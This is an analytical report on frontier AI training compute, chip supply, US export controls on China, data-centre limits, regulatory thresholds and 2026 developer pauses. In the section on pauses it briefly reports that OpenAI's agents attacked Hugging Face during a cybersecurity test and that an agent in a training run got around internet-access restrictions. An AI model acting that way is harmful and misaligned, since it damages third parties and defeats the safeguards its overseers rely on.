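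If training compute had grown 5 times a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest run would have reached 5.6×10^27 FLOP by September 2026. That run would have needed 1.6 million H100e for 100 days, slightly more than all of Colossus 2 could supply. A large developer could probably have done it by combining sites. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have had 4.8 million by September 2026, and the run would have needed a third of them.

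No developer has disclosed a run of that size. The largest published estimate is Epoch's figure of 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, or 140,000 H100e for 100 days. When Grok 4 was released in July 2025, training compute had grown 4 times a year since GPT-4, which was the low end of the trend. By September 2026, a run on the 5-times trend would have used 11 times as much compute as Grok 4. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator, guesses 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a leading 2026 model, or about 370,000 H100e for 100 days, but no disclosure supports this figure. If he is right and no other run was larger, growth since GPT-4 was about 3.3 times a year.

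The lack of larger estimates may only reflect secrecy. Epoch notes that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so its headline growth rate of 5 times a year is poorly tested since then. If nobody had exceeded Grok 4's training compute by September 2026, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged 2.5 times a year. The true figure is probably higher, since developers had several times as many chips as a year earlier, but nothing published shows that it is 5.

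The forecasts for GPT-6 are easier to judge, even though OpenAI has released its GPT-6 models without publishing their training compute. If OpenAI's stock of chips was still growing fourfold a year, the whole stock could have supplied about 2.3×10^28 FLOP at 16 bits in the first eight months of 2026. Riché and Alexander forecast that GPT-6 would use about 2×10^28 FLOP, which is more than three-quarters of that supply. Training at 8 bits would have cut the share to roughly two-fifths, which is possible but would have left much less compute for users and experiments. OpenAI therefore probably used less compute than they forecast. It could not have reached the 2×10^29 FLOP of the hundredfold definition, which would have required more than four times what its entire stock could supply in those eight months, even at 8 bits.

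### Supply, and the developers' share of it

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia began selling the H100 in volume and ChatGPT had just set off a rush of orders.

The stock of chips can grow faster than sales for a while because it started small and sales surged. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, including about 13 million in 2025. At 2.5 times that figure, 2026 sales would be 33 million, bringing the stock to 53 million. The stock would therefore grow 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times the next year. These totals ignore chips that wear out or that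 owners retire.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of chip supply may turn out too low. He expected manufacturers to ship about 100 million H100e in 2028, but on the same projection they would ship over 80 million in 2027 and about 200 million in 2028. Supply is therefore growing at least as fast as he needed, though much more slowly than fivefold a year.

Leading developers have grown faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 20–30% of the chips in operation. Epoch assumes that chips take one or two quarters to install, so only 12–16 million of the 20 million sold were running. Google and Meta own about a third of all AI computing power, but they use much of it for cloud customers and for recommending posts and advertisements. Including Google's and Meta's AI laboratories,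 the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world's total.

The top developers can grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, but only for a few years. In Epoch's illustration, the top two start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. If the world total instead grew 2.6 times a year, as calculated above, they would reach 80% in a little over three years.

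After that, their growth would depend on total production. Epoch calculates that to keep quadrupling their computing power, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch thinks further doublings are feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, it still expects progress to continue, because companies with a constant budget would still be adding newer chips.

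The leading developers already appear to be bidding chips away from others. Epoch reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% in 2026, and it considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic also increased its share of the world's chips by renting Colossus 1, without adding to the total supply. But the shift depends on revenue. If open models take more of the market, as the last year of competition suggests they could, more of the chips will go to whoever runs those models, and budgets will constrain the leaders before chip supply does.

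### Gigawatt plans and construction delays

Developers announce their plans in gigawatts. OpenAI used 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, which Epoch takes to mean perhaps 12. In a memo described in Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* (April 2026), OpenAI claimed it would have 30 GW by 2030 and put Anthropic at 1.4 GW in 2025 and 7–8 GW by the end of 2027.

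OpenAI wrote the memo to show that it was ahead of Anthropic, so it had a reason to choose a large number, but the plan still implies a slowdown. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year until 2025, while going from 12 GW in 2027 to 30 GW in 2030 takes growth of only 1.4 times a year. From 2023 to 2025, its compute per gigawatt grew by about a third a year. If that continues, its total compute would grow about 1.8 times a year after 2027, less than half its recent rate.

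At the efficiency that Epoch's 2024 study assumed for 2030, 30 GW would still power about 70 million H100 equivalents. A third of them could supply 2×10^29 FLOP, enough to train the hundredfold version of GPT-6, in about eight months.

Builders may not finish on time. Tangermann cites reports by Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron that roughly half of the American data centres due to open were late or cancelled because electrical components were scarce and costs had risen sharply. This is consistent with the later finding that builders had not begun clearing land for more than half of the capacity expected in 2027.

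Delays on that scale don't necessarily mean the leading developers get fewer chips. Companies often propose more sites than they will need, and a cancelled project may never have had a customer. The most important sites have done better. In May 2026, xAI was aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2, and by November Epoch estimated that the site had 1.5 million. Chip sales also kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year through 2026. But chips can be sold long before there is a building and electricity for them, so a construction problem would show up in sales figures only after buyers had run out of places to put their chips.

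### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models to support a proposal for limits based on loss. The figures gave outsiders a different way to follow the company's progress in pretraining. The loss measures how well each model, before post-training, predicts code from OpenAI's own software that it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token.

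GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI reports that its models began to solve open problems in mathematics once it upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and the later model gave it 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

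The factor of seven is largely due to how slow the first period was. The first line falls by 0.07 to 0.09 in total, about as much as the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.08). Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that little changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, the large run of early 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. For most of those three years, OpenAI improved its models through post-training, which this measure leaves out.

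The data are good evidence that pretraining still improves models. When GPT-4.5 disappointed customers, one explanation was that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping. If models had already learned nearly everything predictable in the available data, the loss would have flattened whatever developers did, but it fell faster. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the chart the same way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published a curve showing that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

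But the chart doesn't show how many chips the improvement took. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The scaling law isn't enough to calculate that compute, because it relates compute to the reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor that no model can get below, and OpenAI says it doesn't know that floor. The table applies the re-fitted Chinchilla exponent to the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, as if compute had been the only cause.

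| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, before and after | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 5 times GPT-4's |
| 0.5 | 0.41 → 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 → 0.06 | 1,100 times |

The exponent comes from general text and may differ for code, which makes the conversion even less certain. On these assumptions, the same chart could fit a run smaller than GPT-4.5 or one several times larger than the trend for September 2026.

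Developers also improve their models' design and training data, so compute wasn't the only cause. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of the two by training small models with every combination of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer datasets reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. They scored the models on easy benchmarks instead of loss, because loss on a fixed text depends on how closely the training data resemble it. That is also a problem for OpenAI's chart, because a model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better even if its training compute is the same.

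There are also doubts about the measurement itself. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. If they covered 10% more text on average, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 1.00 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some progress after 2023, making the first period look too flat. It wouldn't explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out sample was small. The steep line also covers less than a year and only a few models.

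OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI systems automating the work. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw, gives a similar explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and use computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

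OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while GPT-5 took only about three times the training compute of GPT-4. A developer in that position can enlarge its next few training runs much faster than its stock of chips grows. Once those runs use as much of the stock as the developer is willing to spare, they can grow only as fast as the stock does.

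## Export controls and limits on data centres, 2022–2026

A Chinese developer's stock of chips depends on American export rules as well as on money and production. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has limited which AI chips companies may sell to China. If a rule limits the speed of each chip, the same training run needs more chips or more time. If it also limits the number of chips, the developer has to train for longer or settle for a smaller run.

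### From the H800 to the H200

The first rule covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. It still counts as one H100e, and the slower links reduce utilisation only somewhat. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links and restricted chips based on computing speed alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which reaches only about 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits.

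| Chip | Status for China | H100e per chip | Chips for GPT-4's compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | allowed until October 2023 | 1 | 5,700 |
| H20 | designed for the 2023 limit | 0.15 | 38,000 |
| H200 | case-by-case licences since January 2026 | 1 | 5,700 |
| B200 | barred | 2.25 | 2,500 |

The much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 never took effect. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), it would have sorted all countries into three tiers. Eighteen countries would have kept unrestricted access to American chips, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have faced an effective ban. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

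President Trump then loosened the controls. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) reports that he agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an H100 with more memory. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and chips passing through the US on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

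In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that very few of these chips had reached mainland China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was the main obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. China let in a limited number in August, but most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

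By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. Ten thousand H200s can supply 3.5×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than GPT-4's training took. The 600,000 could supply four times the training compute of Grok 4 in the same time. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The company gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

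### Renting chips abroad

The 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but did not clearly stop them from renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that Chinese companies can rent 1 million H100e in 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that IFP expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

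A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a total processing performance of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at 750.

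That many chips could supply 2.7×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so a data centre just below the threshold could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. A run the size of Grok 4's would need nearly 190 times the threshold to finish in 100 days. A Chinese developer can't avoid the threshold by spreading one run over many small sites, because the sites would have to be networked to share work, and the rule adds together data centres networked in this way.

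The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Sellers need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt from the limit on remote access.

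IFP's forecast, made before the new rule, gives a rough idea of how much the rule could slow the growth of compute available to Chinese companies. It expected the total, counting domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips, to grow from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Without rented chips, the 2027 total would be 6 million, so growth would fall from 1.9 times to 1.3 times. This is close to the worst case for Chinese developers, since some operators may get licences and others may evade the rule. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* quotes a consultant who thinks middlemen could still lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

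The rule could still change, as BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs could strain relations between Washington and Beijing (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Congress is considering several bills that would tighten the controls further. On 30 November Nvidia announced technology that tracks the location of its chips, which would make smuggling harder.

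### Where the chips went

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, so Epoch separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in the country.

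That would put China's total at about 2 million H100e, or 10% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then. The match is reassuring, but the total depends on the smuggling estimate, which is uncertain by a factor of more than five. At the upper end of that estimate, smuggled chips would probably make up more than half of China's total H100e.

Trade statistics provide some direct evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says that this gap resembles established cases of smuggling but does not prove it. At $25,000 per H100, the missing $3.2 billion would buy at most 130,000 chips, a fifth of the median estimate. If the median is right, the rest must have come by other routes. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops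 shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* mentions a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is building a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws 170 MW and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch based these estimates mostly on satellite images. It calculated power consumption from the size and number of the cooling units, which indicate how much heat a building can shed, and inferred the likely chips from Huawei's sales records. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* adds that Epoch compared its power figure with the capacity of the substation and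 the backup generators.

According to Xataka, the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Some 36,000 Nvidia B200s could do the same work, so the controls roughly triple the number of chips Huawei needs. A builder can make up for slow chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a Huawei system with five times as many chips as Nvidia's equivalent. Each chip is about a third as fast, but the whole system is almost twice as fast. It also uses more electricity. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do 2.5 times as much work for the same power.

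China has enough electricity to accept this penalty, but not enough chips. Huawei broke ground at Horinger in October 2023 and had only 19,000 H100e running there by mid-2025. Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 in early 2028, growth of about 1.4 times a year. All of Horinger could repeat a run the size of GPT-4.5's in about 100 days, but a run of 2×10^28 FLOP would take 19 years. Colossus 2 could finish that run in just over a year. Epoch puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 5% if Colossus 2 has the 1.5 million H100e that Epoch gave in November.

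Huawei is unlikely to close this gap soon, because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, which the US restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would therefore be about 1% of Nvidia's, down from just under 4% in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11%. Chinese memory makers may improve faster than Epoch expects, but Hindustan Times reports that the leading one, CXMT, can so far use only a fifth of the HBM3 memory it produces.

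Hindustan Times also cites a UBS forecast that Chinese companies' share of China's AI processor market could rise from 40% in 2025 to almost 90% in 2028. This doesn't contradict Epoch, because the domestic share also rises if imports collapse.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a strong model trained on few chips. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula therefore gives

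> 6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

or 940 H100e for 100 days, about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for less than two months. That implies a utilisation of about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak, so the slower links evidently did not cripple the run. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at the faster 8-bit precision, though.

Chinese developers have kept their final runs small since then. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 1,700 H100e for 100 days. Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that K3 ranked highly on public leaderboards, but that a joint US-UK assessment found it well behind the latest American models at hacking. Moonshot has faced accusations of training K3 partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand and of distilling American models. China's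 embassy called these claims entirely unfounded.

A run ten times the size of K2.5's would need only about a fifth of Horinger for 100 days, so a shortage of chips for the final run can't fully explain such small models. Scarcity probably affects the rest of the work more. Epoch AI found from the share prospectuses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that final training runs account for less than half of their spending on compute for research and development. A developer with few chips has to cut back on experiments or on serving customers, and then has fewer good ideas for its next model.

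Huawei's chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. However, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If those chips matched the Ascend 910C, they would supply about 1.3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so the claim is at least arithmetically possible.

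Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch. IFP recently estimated the lag at 6.5 months. It also estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers, which it calculates should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP attributes the difference between the two leads to distillation.

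The 13-month lag looks reasonable. If training compute grows fivefold each year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful each year, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold each year. A developer with equally good algorithms but a sixteenth of the compute would then be about a year behind.

It is less clear that distillation accounts for the other half. Ho estimates that distillation reduces a follower's compute needs several-fold, which makes IFP's explanation plausible, since halving a 13-month lag requires a saving of about fourfold. But the same saving could come from several causes at once. Chinese developers may have more chips than IFP counts, or use them better, and public tests may overstate their models' abilities. American developers have begun to crack down on distillation, so if the gap now widens, it will be hard to tell whether the crackdown or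 the loss of rented chips is responsible.

### Less demand or different demand

Chinese companies that could not legally buy the fastest chips have mostly looked elsewhere. They rented them in South-East Asia, bought smuggled ones or turned to Huawei, which says it cannot meet demand in China. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the company has put off a full international launch of its AI chips for this reason. The November rule may be harder to evade. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, and smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have less money to wait out a shortage.

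China has so few chips partly because its companies invest less, and not only because of export controls. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the leading American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. China's share of that combined spending is 12%, close to its 10% share of the world's computing power. Chinese companies might invest more if they could buy better chips, but their AI revenue is also small. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

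The controls on chip sales have probably done little to reduce the world's total supply. Packaging and memory limited Nvidia's output, and other customers were bidding up the price of computing power, so a chip that Nvidia couldn't sell to a Chinese company usually went to someone else. The chips that Chinese companies have been renting in Malaysia should also go to other users once their owners find new tenants. Smuggling also moves chips without adding any. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong are an exception because nobody can use them yet, but they are only about 1% of the stock expected at the end of 2026.

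Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment lower the total supply of chips, because Chinese factories make fewer than they otherwise would. The loss is small so far. If Huawei had been able to make three times as many chips in 2026, the added output would have equalled less than 8% of Nvidia's. The loss could grow if Chinese factories would have caught up by 2030 without the controls. It could also shrink, because losing access to foreign chips gives Chinese companies a strong reason to invest in their own.

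CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have provided 1.5 times all the computing power China had at the end of 2025, but less than a tenth of what was sold worldwide in 2026.

### Limits on data-centre sites

Governments can also limit where companies install chips. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026, and local moratoriums block some other proposed US sites. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a pause in 2026 mostly affects sites that would have opened in 2028 or later.

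A developer whose project is blocked can wait, build its own power plant or go elsewhere. Waiting makes the most sense if the pause lasts only a few months, since even gas and solar plants take longer than that to build. If the pause lasts several years, on-site power becomes attractive, provided the authorities exempt sites that don't draw on the grid. Epoch estimates that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips, which suggests that a developer short of time could afford it. On-site power doesn't get around a moratorium on construction, so in that case the developer has to move.

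Singapore's experience suggests that developers will move if a suitable place is nearby. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and did not accept applications again until 2022. Companies built just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which later became a centre for the rented computing power that BIS now wants to control. Malaysia may become more restrictive too. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

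Moving data centres elsewhere works only if other places have spare power. On the current trend, chipmakers will sell over 80 million H100e in 2027. Colossus 2 runs about 1.5 million H100e on roughly a gigawatt, so if new chips are a third more efficient, the chips sold in 2027 would need about 40 GW. The US would need some 30 GW of that to keep its 72% share. One firm expected 37 GW to open there in 2027, but builders had begun work on only about 17 GW of it by August 2026.

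The comparison is rough, because some of those sites are not for AI and companies can put new chips into old buildings. But if power is this scarce, a pause in a large state would delay some computing power as well as relocate it, because some chips would sit in warehouses until a site was ready. Each gigawatt of data-centre capacity that opened a year late would reduce the computation done by up to 2×10^28 FLOP, as much as the GPT-6 run that Riché and Alexander forecast.

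A moratorium in a single town or county can hardly affect the total, since a developer can usually find land in the next one. A long national moratorium in the US would be much harder to avoid, because other countries would have to find room for nearly three-quarters of the world's new chips. At first it would delay the use of those chips. If it lasted for years, buyers with nowhere to install chips would order fewer, and chipmakers would have less reason to build new factories.

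## Thresholds, pauses and proposed ceilings on training, 2023–2026

Export controls and data-centre moratoriums limit training indirectly, by restricting the supply of chips and of places to run them. The EU and two American states have laws that refer directly to training compute, but they use it only to decide which developers have extra duties. Developers that fulfil these duties may train models of any size. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training for a few weeks. By the end of November the heads of both companies were calling for common limits on how fast or how far developers go, but neither developers nor governments had agreed on any.

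### Duties above a threshold

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as transparency bills, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Training with 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 H100e running for 100 days, and 10^26 takes about 29,000. Colossus 2 could supply the first amount in five hours and the second in two days.

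Compute thresholds are a less direct way to regulate models than limits on what they can do, but a developer can calculate compute before training starts. Governments often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even after release, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the same reason, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

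Epoch AI has identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that may have been. Most came out before the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, so the list can't show whether the duties discourage developers from training models this large. The three laws don't stop developers from exceeding the thresholds, and Grok 4 was trained with about 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one.

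A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure could range from 61 to 528, depending on investment and on how many developers stay near the frontier. Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it applied only to a few frontier systems.

But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched GPT-5, is below even the EU threshold, and GPT-5 itself is below 10^26. So a regulator that keeps the threshold constant will cover many models that have become ordinary and miss some that are close to the best.

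Outsiders also can't reliably tell whether a model exceeds a threshold. Epoch's list gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, but Epoch's later estimate of the hardware implies about 2.7×10^26, and the American threshold is between the two. Regulators therefore depend on developers' figures.

Anthropic published a framework for federal law in June 2026 that would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants the government to review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with tests of capability. The framework would also let an agency block or withdraw a model that poses an unacceptable risk, which the EU threshold and the two state thresholds do not do by themselves.

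Belfield describes how a threshold could become a limit. Governments could first require a risk assessment before each large run, then require their approval, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. A developer that refused to comply would lose access to advanced chips. Regulators could block a run, but there would still be no fixed maximum size.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits training compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the companies also agreed to establish safety standards. He hopes limits based on pretraining loss will become part of the discussion of those standards, so he evidently does not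 think the accord already contains them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research environments and monitor more of them, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run was also on hold. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August.

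The next pause, in September, was broader. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access on 20 September.

Anthropic's first pause was narrower. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

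| Developer | What it stopped | When | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Restarted, but the September pause may have stopped it again |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | From September | At least partly over |
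| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest | On hold |

The end date of OpenAI's September pause is unclear. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* calls the pause temporary and notes that OpenAI has since announced more powerful models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 26 November. A developer has to test a model before releasing it, so testing had almost certainly resumed by then.

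The release is weaker evidence about training. OpenAI could have finished pretraining GPT-6.2 before September and only refined it afterwards. The same is true of the unreleased model in Pachocki's loss data, which predicts text better than GPT-6.2. OpenAI is probably training large models again, but neither model proves it.

Anthropic's second pause is the only one that directly delays a new pretraining run. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November so that it could improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety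 concerns* (2026)).

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. His description is fair, since the median model at the top of Epoch's index has stayed there for only about seven weeks. Anthropic's share price still rose 16% that day.

In every case the developer chose what to stop and when to start again, so the pauses were quick to arrange and easy to end.

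### Proposals for common limits

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. That year, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that a developer pause some of its work whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, that other developers pause related work, and that all of them resume once they had met certain safety thresholds.

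Newer proposals differ mainly in what they would limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the strictest. In 2026 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Pachocki then published a proposal along with OpenAI's loss data, and Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November.

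| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute, at 10^24 FLOP, and some research | A coalition led by the US and China | Evidence that development can continue without catastrophic risk |
| Employees' letter | The pace of automated AI development, at no stated level | Governments, once the tools exist | Left open |
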